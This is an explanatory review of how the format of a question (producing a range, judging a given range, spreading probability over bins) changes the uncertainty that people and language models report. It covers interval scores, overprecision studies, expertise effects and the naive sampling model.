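# How the format of a question changes the uncertainty that people and language models report

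## What are the ways to ask for uncertainty about a number, and how is a distortion detected?

Elicitation means drawing out what someone knows about an uncertain quantity and expressing it as probabilities. Engineers, epidemiologists and policy analysts use it when data alone cannot settle a number they need, such as the yearly maintenance cost of a new aircraft or the hospital beds a city will need next month. Researchers now ask language models the same kinds of questions. The form of the question can change the answer. The same person, with the same information, may seem far more certain when giving a range than when judging how likely a given range is. A difference in reported uncertainty that comes only from the form of the question is called a format effect.

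The probabilities here are subjective, meaning that they measure how strongly one person believes that something is the case. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) traces this idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to later work by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. Two people who know different things may assign different probabilities to the same event without either making a mistake. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls the two usual roles in an elicitation the expert, who knows about the quantity, and the analyst, who asks the questions and turns the replies into a probability distribution.

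On this view, a belief about a number is that distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over all the values the number might take. A best guess is only one of those values. The cumulative distribution gives, for each value, the probability that the number is no higher than that value, so its curve rises from 0 at the far left to 1 at the far right. An analyst can also use the curve to go from a probability to a value. The 5% quantile is the value with 5% of the probability below it, and the median is the 50% quantile. Older papers call a quantile a "fractile".

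Any question about the belief asks for part or all of this curve. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), a handbook for interviewers, sorts the questions by what the analyst holds fixed. In interval production, the analyst fixes a probability, say 90%, and the respondent gives the range. In a fixed-value question, the analyst names a value or a range and the respondent gives its probability. With a range, the task is called interval evaluation. A distribution format asks for the whole curve, typically by dividing the possible values into bins and having the respondent spread 100% over them, as the SPIES method does.

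Comparison questions don't require the respondent to give any numbers. The manual's preferred tool is a disk with an orange sector and a fixed pointer. For the same prize, the respondent chooses to bet either that next year's budget will stay under some figure or that the spun disk will stop with the pointer in the orange. The analyst enlarges or shrinks the orange sector until the respondent has no preference. The orange share of the disk is then the respondent's probability that the budget will stay under that figure. Stael von Holstein and Matheson recommended starting this way because most of their interviewees found it difficult to give direct numerical answers. In other comparison methods, such as MOLE, the respondent chooses between possible values of the quantity itself.

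### One belief, several answers

Suppose a respondent's belief about a number is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. In any normal distribution, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean and 5% lies more than 1.645 above it, so the middle 90% of this one runs from 83.6 to 116.4. The value 110 is one standard deviation above the mean, so 84.1% of the probability lies below it. The probability in a bin is the amount below its upper end minus the amount below its lower end. Since 97.7% lies below 120, the bin from 110 to 120 contains 13.6%.

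| Question | Answer that follows from the belief |
|---|---|
| Which range are you 90% sure contains the number? | 83.6 to 116.4 |
| How likely is the number to be below 110? | 84% |
| How likely is it to lie between 90 and 110? | 68% |
| Spread 100% over: below 80, 80–90, 90–100, 100–110, 110–120, above 120 | 2, 14, 34, 34, 14, 2 |
| Would you rather bet on above 100 or below 100? | No preference |
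| Which is more likely to be closer to the truth, 100 or 110? | 100 (with probability 69%) |

The calculation also works in reverse. An analyst who hears only "83.6 to 116.4", and who knows the belief is normal, can take the midpoint as the mean and divide half the width by 1.645 to get the standard deviation. The analyst can then calculate every other row of the table. The formats are equivalent in this sense, and if a respondent reported a stable belief without error, the answers would not reveal which question came first.

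The analyst's arithmetic can create a gap between answers even when the respondent has done nothing wrong. An analyst who sees only the six bins, and assumes that probability is even within each bin, will place the 5% and 95% quantiles at 82 and 118, which makes the interval about a tenth wider than the true one. The request for "a 90% interval" is also ambiguous, because the range below 112.8 holds 90% of this belief too. Most studies mean the equal-tailed interval, which leaves out 5% on each side, and there is a technical reason to prefer it. The statisticians Brehmer and Gneiting proved that a scoring rule can make the equal-tailed interval a forecaster's uniquely best answer, but that no scoring rule does this for the shortest interval across the distributions that matter in practice.

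### Checking ranges against the truth

Once the true values are known, the simplest check is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Psychologists call this the hit rate. Calibration is the broader idea that stated probabilities should match how often events occur. For example, about 80% of the statements a respondent holds with 80% confidence should be true. If a respondent's 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time, the intervals are badly calibrated and the respondent shows overprecision, which is too much certainty about where a value lies.

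Overprecision is one of three things that researchers have called overconfidence. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separated it from overestimation, which is thinking one's performance was better than it was, and overplacement, which is wrongly thinking it was better than other people's. A student who got three of ten quiz answers right but believes she got five has overestimated. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low against others. Both errors reverse on easy tasks, while overprecision is more persistent.

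The most common experimental design cannot separate excessive certainty about a fact from an inflated view of one's own performance. In that design, a participant answers a question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then states the probability that the answer is right. If that probability is too high, the participant is both too certain of the fact and too optimistic about their performance. Asking for a range for a number makes it possible to separate the two. For example, a student can be 90% sure of having scored below five and be wrong about that far more than 10% of the time. This student shows overprecision despite having a low opinion of their own result.

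Coverage is a flawed measure of quality because a respondent can achieve it without conveying any information. Someone who answers every question with "between zero and a trillion" will almost never miss. Requiring exactly 90% coverage doesn't solve the problem, because the same respondent can give that range nine times out of ten and an impossible range the tenth time. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim as sharpness subject to calibration, meaning intervals that are as narrow as possible while still containing the truth as often as stated.

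The interval score puts both requirements into one number. Machine-learning papers often call it the Winkler score, after Robert Winkler, who used a version of it in 1972. In the form that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain for COVID-19 forecasts, an interval from l to u receives

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval, if the true value lies outside)

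where α is the probability the respondent leaves outside, so 0.10 for a 90% interval. Lower is better. Take a 90% interval of width 10 that misses the truth by 5. The multiplier is 2/0.10 = 20, the penalty is 20 × 5 = 100, and the score is 110. An interval of width 110 that contained the truth would have scored the same.

The multiplier 2/α rewards honest reporting. Moving the upper end out by one unit always adds one point to the score, where lower is better, but subtracts 2/α points if the truth lies beyond that end. These effects balance on average when the probability of a value above the upper end is α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. Respondents therefore minimize the score they expect by reporting the 5% and 95% quantiles of their belief. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. For the belief with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the honest interval has an expected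 score of about 41, compared with 53 for the narrower interval 90–110 and 60 for the wider interval 70–130.

Judging intervals by coverage and average width can be misleading. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a quantity whose volatility changed from step to step, using three rules for setting 95% intervals. All three achieved 95% coverage. The rule with the narrowest intervals on average achieved this by shrinking them to a single point when the quantity was most volatile. It had a worse interval score than a rule whose intervals were slightly wider on average but widened and narrowed with the volatility.

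The usual score for a whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score. It measures how far the reported cumulative curve lies from a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. If the forecast is a single number, it equals the absolute error. A suitably weighted average of interval scores at many probability levels approximates this score, so forecasters who report only ranges can be evaluated in nearly the same way.

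### Three meanings of distortion

The claim that a format "distorts" uncertainty may mean that answers disagree with each other, disagree with the facts, or leave out something the respondent knows. Detecting each of these requires different evidence.

Disagreement between answers is a failure of coherence, the requirement that a set of probabilities obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 95 to 105 as a 90% interval and then puts the chance of that same range at 60% has contradicted themselves, and an interviewer can see this without knowing the true value. Stael von Holstein and Matheson included a similar check in their interviews. After finding the respondent's quartiles, the three values that divide the belief into four equally likely parts, the interviewer asks whether the respondent would rather bet on the number falling between the first and third quartiles or outside them.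 Each side should hold half the probability, so any preference reveals an inconsistency, though not which of the earlier answers was wrong.

Randomly assigning people to different question formats can also reveal a distortion. O'Hagan asked course participants for the probabilities that more than 8 million and more than 2 million people in England and Wales had declared themselves Muslim in the 2011 census. Roughly 90 people saw each order of the two questions. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average to both, and the pattern held in all ten courses apart from one inversion. The groups differed only in the order of the questions, so we can tell that the order affected the answers without knowing the census figure. In a smaller experiment, O'Hagan asked how long a taxi ride to Heathrow Airport might take. Some participants first gave a time they were 95% sure the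 ride would not exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes, which suggests that they took "95%" to mean little more than "very likely". O'Hagan cautions that these were convenience samples, and the taxi exercise used a single course.

Coherent answers can still be inaccurate. A respondent could answer every question in the table above from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and never contradict themselves, even if the true values were regularly ten units from its center. Detecting this requires comparing the answers with many true values, because even a perfectly calibrated person who gives twenty 90% intervals will capture 16 or fewer of the true values about 13% of the time. Low coverage also need not mean that respondents were too sure of themselves, since, as O'Hagan points out, researchers may unconsciously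 pick facts with surprising answers.

Lost information is the hardest of the three to detect, because answers can be coherent and well calibrated overall and still leave out some of what the respondent knows. Suppose a person judges two equally common kinds of quantity, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 for one kind and 30 for the other. The person can tell the two kinds apart but gives every range the same width, 38 units either side of the best guess. Overall coverage is 90%, with nearly 100% on the easy kind and 80% on the hard kind. But the average interval score is worse than it would be for ranges fitted to each kind, at about 105 against 83. An observer cannot know in advance that this respondent could have given better ranges, so the usual evidence is that a second format, put to the same respondent, produces answers that score better or that separate the easy cases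 from the hard ones.

### Three readings of a language model

An analyst can measure a language model's uncertainty through stated confidence, token probabilities or repeated sampling. For stated confidence, the model writes out a probability or a range, as a person would if asked. Token probabilities are produced as the model generates text. It writes in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens in an answer serve as a measure of the model's confidence in that answer. Repeated sampling needs only the model's replies. The analyst asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and looks at how much the answers vary.

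*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to get a 90% interval for a number from a language model: ask it for the two ends, sample many answers and take their 5% and 95% quantiles, or turn the probabilities of the first token into a distribution over whole numbers. Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, which leaves stated confidence and sampling (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*).

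The three readings may not describe the same belief. If a model's internal distribution matched the bell curve above but the model always replied with its best estimate, it would return 100 every time, and its samples would show no uncertainty. Stated confidence may reflect a learned style of speaking more than knowledge, a weakness that Wang and Zhang stress. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small models' stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities on the same difficult ten-option questions, and was even further above their accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training on human preferences can harm the calibration of token probabilities so much that stated confidence is sometimes the better guide. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the same answer also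 receives a different token probability when the prompt asks how sure the model is than when it contains only the question.

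## How far off are the ranges people produce, and does expertise or wording help?

Much of the research on ranges goes back to an attempt to teach people to give better ones. For *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, written in 1969 and published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people at Harvard for quantiles directly. Half of the true values should have fallen between the first and third quartiles, but only about one in three did. Alpert and Raiffa doubted that telling people to widen their ranges would be enough, because the size of the error varied so much from question to question and person to person.

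Later researchers mostly asked for 90% intervals, and the results were worse. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, reported that the intervals typically contained the true value 30% to 60% of the time. In the experiment in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), participants gave each estimate twice, with 90% limits each time. Some broke the problem into parts, and others considered why their first answer might be wrong. In every condition, the limits contained the true value 30% to 35% of the time on average.

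Many of these studies used trivia, such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant, so the researchers may have picked surprising facts. Work on real projects avoids that problem. In *Better Sure than Safe?* (2004), Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken searched more than 100 software projects at six organizations and found only three with records that let them compare the planned range of hours for each activity with the hours actually spent. The developers had given minimum and maximum values that the actual effort was "very unlikely" to fall outside, and these ranges contained the actual effort for 33%, 44% and 21% of activities. In 13 student projects with explicit 90% intervals, average coverage was 62%. The students had learned about overconfidence in their course, and nobody expected narrow ranges from them, so the comparison does not show that professionals are worse judges.

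Ranges like these can be costly. McKenzie and colleagues retell how a large American manufacturer planned a new factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. Demand exceeded the range, and the factory could not keep up.

### Too narrow, or only erratic?

Low coverage does not prove that someone's ranges are too narrow on average. The ranges could have the right average width but vary at random around it. For example, if a person's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a correct 80% interval extends 12.8 units either side of the best guess. If the person instead makes half of the ranges 50% too narrow and the other half 50% too wide, the narrow ones will contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%. Overall coverage falls to 71%, although the average width is right. Narrowing a range reduces coverage more than widening it by the same amount increases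 it, because most of the probability lies near the center.

In 2004, the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman separated the two causes by measuring how far the truth lay from people's central estimates, instead of counting how often it fell inside their ranges. The width of a range implies an average error for the central estimate. For a bell curve, that error is 62% of the half-width of an 80% interval, so a range extending 16 units either side implies an average error of about 10. Soll and Klayman divided the average error that people's ranges implied by the average error they actually made. Random variation in width largely cancels out in an average, so ranges that were only erratic would give a ratio near 1, while ranges that were systematically too narrow would give a lower one.

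Both causes contributed, but systematic narrowness was the main one. In some cases the ranges were only 40% as wide as the respondents' accuracy required. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval that narrow would contain the true answer only 39% of the time. The gap also differed considerably between topics and between men and women.

Wording made a large difference. Soll and Klayman asked some people for a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. They asked others separately for a low value that they were 90% sure the answer exceeded and a high value that they were 90% sure it fell below. Each bound leaves out 10%, so together they should also form an 80% range. The ranges contained the answer 39% of the time with the single question and 57% with separate questions, an improvement that closed less than half of the gap to 80%.

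A three-point version of the task asks for the median as well as the two bounds. In Soll and Klayman's third experiment, coverage was about the same whether people gave the median before, between or after the bounds, which suggests that stating a central value first does not make people set their bounds too close to it.

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, also got wider ranges by asking for the lower and upper bounds separately. One group gave only lower bounds and another gave only upper bounds, and the two sets together spanned more than the ranges of people who gave both. Asking which values were improbable, instead of which range probably contained the answer, also widened the ranges. Soll and Klayman attributed the benefit of separate questions to people searching their memory again for each one and finding different evidence.

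### The requested probability barely changes the width

A 99% interval should be much wider than a 50% interval for the same quantity. Jørgensen and colleagues tested this on 105 computer science students, who estimated the hours they would need for a programming task. The researchers split them into four groups that differed only in the confidence level requested. They measured width as the maximum minus the minimum, divided by the most likely value.

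| Confidence requested | Median relative width | Width expected if the 50% group was right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The last column assumes a bell curve. The students never wrote the program, so the experiment cannot show which of the four groups gave ranges of the right width, but at most one could have. Teigen and Jørgensen asked about general knowledge and found the same stability across high and low confidence levels, in words as well as numbers.

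Professionals did little better. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* (2014), Jørgensen paid 62 experienced developers their ordinary rates to estimate the work in building a program that recommends running shoes. Half gave a 98% interval and half an 80% interval. The instructions explained the percentages as frequencies, for example that the actual effort should fall inside the range in about 98 of 100 similar situations. The median relative width was 0.44 for the 98% intervals and 0.40 for the 80% intervals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by records of estimation errors from 42 projects and 443 smaller tasks, the 98% intervals should have been about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% intervals. With 62 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but not one that large.

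Each person in these experiments saw only one confidence level. Jørgensen and colleagues expected that someone asked for both a 50% and a 99% interval would make the second one wider. A related exercise with 101 students partly supports this. *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* showed them statistical confidence intervals, which come from sample data rather than personal belief, and asked them to redraw each one for a different level. Three quarters changed the width in the right direction, though often by too little. When they shrank a 95% interval to 50%, the average result was as wide as a 63% interval should be. The other quarter believed that a higher confidence level meant a narrower interval.

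If people give much the same range whatever confidence level they are asked for, their apparent calibration will depend on the level the researcher chooses. Budescu and Du's 2007 results fit this pattern. Their participants' 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide. Jørgensen therefore argues that researchers should attribute narrow ranges at least partly to neglect of the confidence level rather than to overconfidence.

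Neglect cannot be the whole explanation, since Alpert and Raiffa found that even 50% ranges were too narrow. Teigen and Jørgensen's results point to both causes. They asked participants for 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain, then asked how likely those intervals were to contain the answer. Confidence could be 50% or less, so many participants had never been 90% sure of their "90%" ranges. But the ranges contained the answer even less often than these revised estimates implied, so participants were also overconfident. The follow-up question is a form of interval evaluation, which usually brings confidence closer to accuracy than interval production does.

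### What expertise changes

Earlier studies reviewed by McKenzie and colleagues gave little evidence that experts' ranges contain the truth more often than other people's. When professionals in advertising, oil and money management gave 90% and 95% intervals for questions about their own industries, the intervals contained the truth 40% to 60% of the time. In a study of exchange-rate forecasts, experts' best guesses tended to be better than those of informed amateurs, but the two groups did not differ in how often their ranges for one day and one week ahead contained the truth, which was 40% to 56% of the time.

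Professional auditors did much better: their 98% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. However, they had also received detailed training in probability, stated several quantiles for each account balance, and had a chance to revise their answers. The study had no novices for comparison, so the auditors' success may owe more to the procedure than to their knowledge of auditing.

McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups could not be mistaken for effects of expertise. Everyone gave 90% intervals after reading that they should expect about four of the 40 to miss the correct answer.

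On questions with percentages as answers, such as the share of students who came from San Diego, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference too small to be reliable. Experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth, which should have made them contain it more often, but they were also narrower, which had the opposite effect.

These effects can cancel, as in this example. Suppose a novice's best guesses have errors with a standard deviation of 20, and the novice's ranges extend 11 units either side of each guess. An expert's errors and ranges are both half as large, with a standard deviation of 10 and ranges that extend 5.5 units. Both people's ranges will capture the truth 42% of the time. The expert's are still far more useful, with an average interval score of about 84 against the novice's 168 (lower is better). Widening them to true 90% intervals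 would roughly halve the expert's score, to about 41.

On questions that asked for quantities, coverage was slightly higher for experts (43%) than for novices (36%). The experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their ranges were not reliably narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect the difference arose because the technology figures were so large. The true answers to those questions averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the questions about the university, and students may have struggled to make their ranges wide enough. The researchers regard this pattern as the exception, but they did not test their explanation.

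People overestimate how often experts' ranges contain the truth. McKenzie and colleagues described the experiment to another 136 students and asked them to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with better midpoints. But they also expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time, and the actual figure was 44%. Their prediction for novices, 48%, was much more accurate.

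Technical knowledge can even make a range worse. Jørgensen and colleagues gave 20 professionals the specification of a finished software project that had taken about 2,400 hours. All their best guesses were too low, and only two of the 20 ranges included 2,400. Both came from engagement managers, who handle contracts and customers, while the developers' and project managers' ranges all fell short of it. The developers had broken the work into detailed tasks, and the researchers suggest that such a list easily omits unforeseen work. However, all 20 people judged the same project, so much of the result could be explained by that project being unusually slow.

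#### Why experience does not correct the error

One obstacle is that people can see a range's width immediately but can check its calibration only over many outcomes, and the software organizations in Jørgensen and colleagues' search had rarely kept the records to do so. Regular feedback helps. In an experiment by two of the same researchers, 12 software professionals gave 90% intervals for 30 completed tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. Their intervals contained the actual effort 64% of the time on the first ten tasks, 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten.

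Another obstacle is that people want ranges to be informative. Suppose one person says that a house will sell for $480,000 to $520,000, another says $200,000 to $800,000, and it sells for $525,000. McKenzie and colleagues expect many people would prefer the first estimate, even though it missed. One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that managers would take a very wide range as a sign of incompetence, and that it was better to miss the truth more often than to give a meaningless range. Participants in experiments usually lose nothing by favoring informative ranges. A comment under the LessWrong essay *the case for overconfidence is overstated* points out that most interval studies do not pay people under a rule that makes an honest range their best answer.

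If people give narrower ranges when they know more, the width of a range should at least indicate which estimates to trust. The evidence is mixed. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), participants predicted whether published findings would replicate, and best estimates with narrower ranges were more accurate. But in the software projects, Jørgensen and colleagues found no significant relationship between the width of a range and the accuracy of its best estimate.

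### Letting respondents set their own confidence

If people tend to ignore the requested probability, an interviewer can leave it out. The four-step question, which Speirs-Bridge and colleagues introduced in 2010 for eliciting estimates from experts, asks for:

1. the lowest realistic value
2. the highest realistic value
3. a best estimate
4. the probability that the range from lowest to highest contains the true value.

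The expert produces a range and then evaluates how likely it is to contain the true value. An expert who would have given 40 to 80 as a "90% interval" can now give the same range and say they are only 50% sure of it. An analyst who needs a 90% interval must then rescale the range by assuming a shape for the expert's probability distribution. For a bell curve, going from 50% to 90% multiplies the width by 2.4, which turns 40–80 into roughly 11–109. The result depends heavily on the confidence the expert states. If the expert had said 70%, the multiplier would have been 1.6.

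Stating the extremes first is supposed to make experts consider a wider range of evidence and keep them from fixing on their best estimate. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, noted that nobody seemed to have tested whether this order improves the best estimate. Earlier evidence on how the order affects the ranges was contradictory. A 1991 study found that giving a best estimate first made people less overconfident, while Soll and Klayman found no effect.

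Mandel and colleagues ran three online experiments, the first two with 299 and 357 American and Canadian adults after exclusions. One group gave a best estimate before the range and the confidence rating, and the other gave it last. All the answers were percentages. Because participants could look up facts online, two thirds of the questions were about the other people in the survey, such as the share who had petted a cat in the past three days.

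The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of best estimates in eight of nine tests, and it did not affect the calibration of the ranges. This is good evidence against relying on the order to improve answers, at least when members of the public answer percentage questions. The tests don't show whether the confidence step helps, because both groups rated their own ranges and neither had to produce a range for a fixed probability.

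Another approach accepts that intuitive ranges are too narrow and widens them afterwards. The statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a rule for doing this in December 2025. Gelman thinks people who have heard about the bias may already have widened their ranges by some unknown amount, so the rule starts from a deliberately naive range. People make a guess and add bounds that seem reasonable, without thinking hard about the probability. Gelman assumes that such a range will contain the truth about a third of the time, as Alpert and Raiffa's 50% ranges did. For a bell curve, raising coverage from 33% to 50% means multiplying the width by 1.56, which Gelman rounds to 1.5. Multiplying the new width by 3 gives a 95% interval. For quantities that must be positive, both steps use a logarithmic scale, so the bounds move by ratios instead of differences.

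Gelman tested the rule on only one example, the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady. The naive range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, and the rule widened it to a 50% interval of about 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the naive range. Gelman sent the proposal to the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who replied that no mathematical correction would work consistently, though some psychological methods might help a lot.

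The software data give some reason to share that doubt. In one of the industrial projects, the average relative width was 0.35, and Jørgensen and colleagues calculated that the ranges would have needed a relative width of about 3.0 to contain 90% of the actual efforts. Gelman's full widening to 95% would increase the relative width of a typical range in that project to only about 1.7. The researchers also doubted that the project would have accepted ranges as wide as its own record showed were necessary.

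## Why do people judge a given range better than they produce one?

Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared the two kinds of question in an experiment first reported in 1975 and published in 1978. About 40 students answered questions about 20 uncertain quantities, such as the population of Canada. Two groups supplied values, giving the 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% quantiles of their belief about each quantity. One group saw the chances as probabilities and the other as odds, where 99:1 means 99%. Three more groups supplied the chances. They saw five possible values for each quantity and judged how likely the true figure was to exceed each one. One of these groups answered in probabilities, one in odds and one in odds on a logarithmic scale. Both kinds of answer give points on a cumulative probability curve, so the researchers could compare all five groups at the same points.

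| What the students supplied | True values between the 25% and 75% quantiles (should be 50%) | True values outside the 1% and 99% quantiles (should be 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Values, for stated probabilities | 42% | 34% |
| Values, for stated odds | 53% | 24% |
| Probabilities, for stated values | 57% | 5% |
| Odds, for stated values | 47% | 5% |
| Odds on a logarithmic scale, for stated values | 31% | 20% |

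Students who gave ordinary probabilities or odds did far better in the tails than students who gave values. Most of that advantage disappeared among students who used the logarithmic scale, so being given a value does not explain the advantage by itself. Each group had only seven to nine people. The researchers also chose the values, which could serve as hints. A student who has no idea how many people live in Canada learns something from a question that mentions 25 million.

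*New and Old Biases in Subjective Probability Distributions* (Fujii, Seaver and Edwards, 1977) followed this up with 66 students and questions about percentages. Again, too many true values fell in the extreme tails when students supplied quantiles, but not when they supplied odds. The researchers thought much of the difference probably arose because students avoided extreme answers on the odds scale. Someone who never goes as far as 99:1 leaves extra probability in the tails, whatever they believe, so the truth seldom falls outside their extreme quantiles. Students in both formats also placed their estimates too close to 50%, which accounted for a considerable number of the misses.

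Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) called the gap "format dependence". Hansson, Juslin and Winman summarize the findings in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003). People who chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 50% to 100% showed almost no overconfidence on average. People who rated a single statement from 0% to 100% showed a little, and people who produced ranges showed a great deal. Often only about 40% of true values fell inside ranges that people had called 100% certain.

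These comparisons were still uneven, because the people giving probabilities judged one-sided statements, such as "Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants", while the people producing ranges had to set both ends. Hansson and colleagues therefore had both groups work with the same ranges. Twenty students each produced 120 ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Another 20 students each received one producer's 120 ranges in random order and judged the probability that each range contained the true figure.

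The evaluators' average confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than the share of ranges that were right. The producers' excess was significantly larger, by roughly 16 points if we work back from the published test statistics. The ranges were identical, so their difficulty and a researcher's choice of values can't explain the difference. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reported two experiments in which evaluating the same intervals almost eliminated the overconfidence that appeared when people produced them.

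Weather forecasters are an exception. In two studies, Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for quantiles of the next day's high temperature. Ranges that should have contained 75% of the temperatures contained 73% in one study and 79% in the other. The five forecasters who produced ranges were better calibrated than the four who gave probabilities for fixed ranges. These nine people are a small and unusual group because they get feedback on their forecasts every day, but their results show that people can produce well-calibrated ranges.

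### Turning judgments into a range

An analyst often needs a 90% interval, and interval evaluation yields only a probability for whatever range the analyst happened to show. Winman, Hansson and Juslin proposed adaptive interval assessment, or ADINA, to get around this:

1. The analyst sets a target probability, such as 90%.
2. A computer shows the respondent a range, for example 30 to 50 million for the population of Burma.
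3. The respondent states the probability that the range contains the true value.
4. If the answer is below 90%, the computer shows a wider range. If it is above 90%, the computer shows a narrower one.
5. The respondent judges the new range, and the cycle continues until the stated probability reaches 90%. The last range shown is the respondent's 90% interval.

The result has the same form as the answer to an interval production question, but the respondent has only ever evaluated ranges.

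Practice at evaluating ranges does not seem to teach people to produce better ones. After judging their 120 ranges, the evaluators in Hansson and colleagues' study produced their own for the same countries. Their overconfidence rose significantly, to about the level of the students who had produced ranges from the start. The evaluators had worked without feedback or ADINA's adjustments, so the result does not rule out a lasting benefit from ADINA itself. It does suggest that analysts should judge given ranges for every question that matters, rather than only as practice for producing their own.

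### A few remembered cases

*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) explains the difference with the naive sampling model. According to the model, people accurately describe the few cases they remember but mistakenly treat those cases as if they had the same properties as the whole population.

Someone who does not know the population of Burma, but knows that it is in Asia, might recall four other Asian countries with populations of 5, 20, 50 and 100 million. If asked how likely Burma's population is to be between 25 and 60 million, they answer 25%, because one of the four recalled countries is in that range. If asked for a range, they use quantiles of the same four numbers. With the interpolation rule that Hansson and colleagues used in their simulations, a 50% range runs from about 16 to 63 million, and a 100% range runs from 5 to 100 million, the smallest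 and largest populations recalled.

Counting works well even with a few cases. If 60% of Asian countries have populations in some range, each country recalled at random has a 60% chance of being one of them. The share of recalled countries inside the range is therefore an unbiased estimate, averaging 60% whether the person recalls four countries or forty. However, a small sample usually has a smaller spread than the full set of countries, because it seldom includes the extremes. Its center is also likely to be some distance from the center of the full set.

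A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. It uses the mean and standard deviation of the recalled cases, whereas the original model uses their quantiles. Let the population be a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and let the person recall four cases at random. The standard deviation of those four numbers, calculated by dividing by n = 4, will average only about 8. The mean of the four will typically miss 100 by several units, since it varies with a standard deviation of 10/√4 = 5. If the person reports

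sample mean ± 1.645 × sample standard deviation

as a 90% interval, it will contain a new case only about 71% of the time. Someone who knew the true standard deviation and had only the center wrong would reach 86%. To reach 90% from four cases, the person would have to multiply the sample standard deviation by 3.04 instead of 1.645, which makes the range almost twice as wide. Recalling ten cases would raise coverage to 83% with no correction at all.

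The original model predicts worse results. If a person recalls n cases, a new case is equally likely to take any of n + 1 positions when ranked with them, and two of those positions lie outside the recalled range. The new case therefore falls within the range with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 60% for four cases. A 90% interval based on quantiles of those four cases is narrower than their full range, so it must contain the truth less than 60% of the time. This is much closer to the 30% to 60% that McKenzie and colleagues reported for earlier experiments. A person would need to recall 19 cases for even the full range to contain the truth 90% of the time.

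The same applies to ranges with lower stated confidence. Hansson and colleagues calculated that a 50% interval from four cases would contain 39% of the population if the sample had the right center, and 34% once they allowed for errors in the center. They also ran the model on the population sizes of 188 countries, using the other countries on the same continent as the cases a person might recall. With three recalled cases, ranges produced at "100%" confidence contained half of the true values, as the formula predicts. When the simulation drew a fresh sample to judge the same ranges, average confidence was close to the share of ranges that contained the true value.

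Judgments of a given range can be correct on average even if individual judgments are inaccurate. A respondent who recalls four cases and reports the share that fall inside the range can only answer 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the range contains 90% of the population, about two thirds of such respondents would answer 100%, most of the rest would answer 75%, and the average would be 90%. Hansson and colleagues measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct ranges, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A near-zero result therefore does not mean that each probability is well calibrated.

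This roughness could also affect ADINA. If a range contains 70% of the population, a person who draws four fresh cases will find all four inside it 24% of the time. The person would then report being certain, and ADINA would stop widening the range too early. If the person instead keeps the same four cases in mind throughout, ADINA will widen the range only until it includes all four, and coverage will again be about 60%. According to the model, ADINA should work best when the displayed ranges do not come from the person's own recalled cases and when judging them prompts the person to search memory again.

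### Tests of the sampling model

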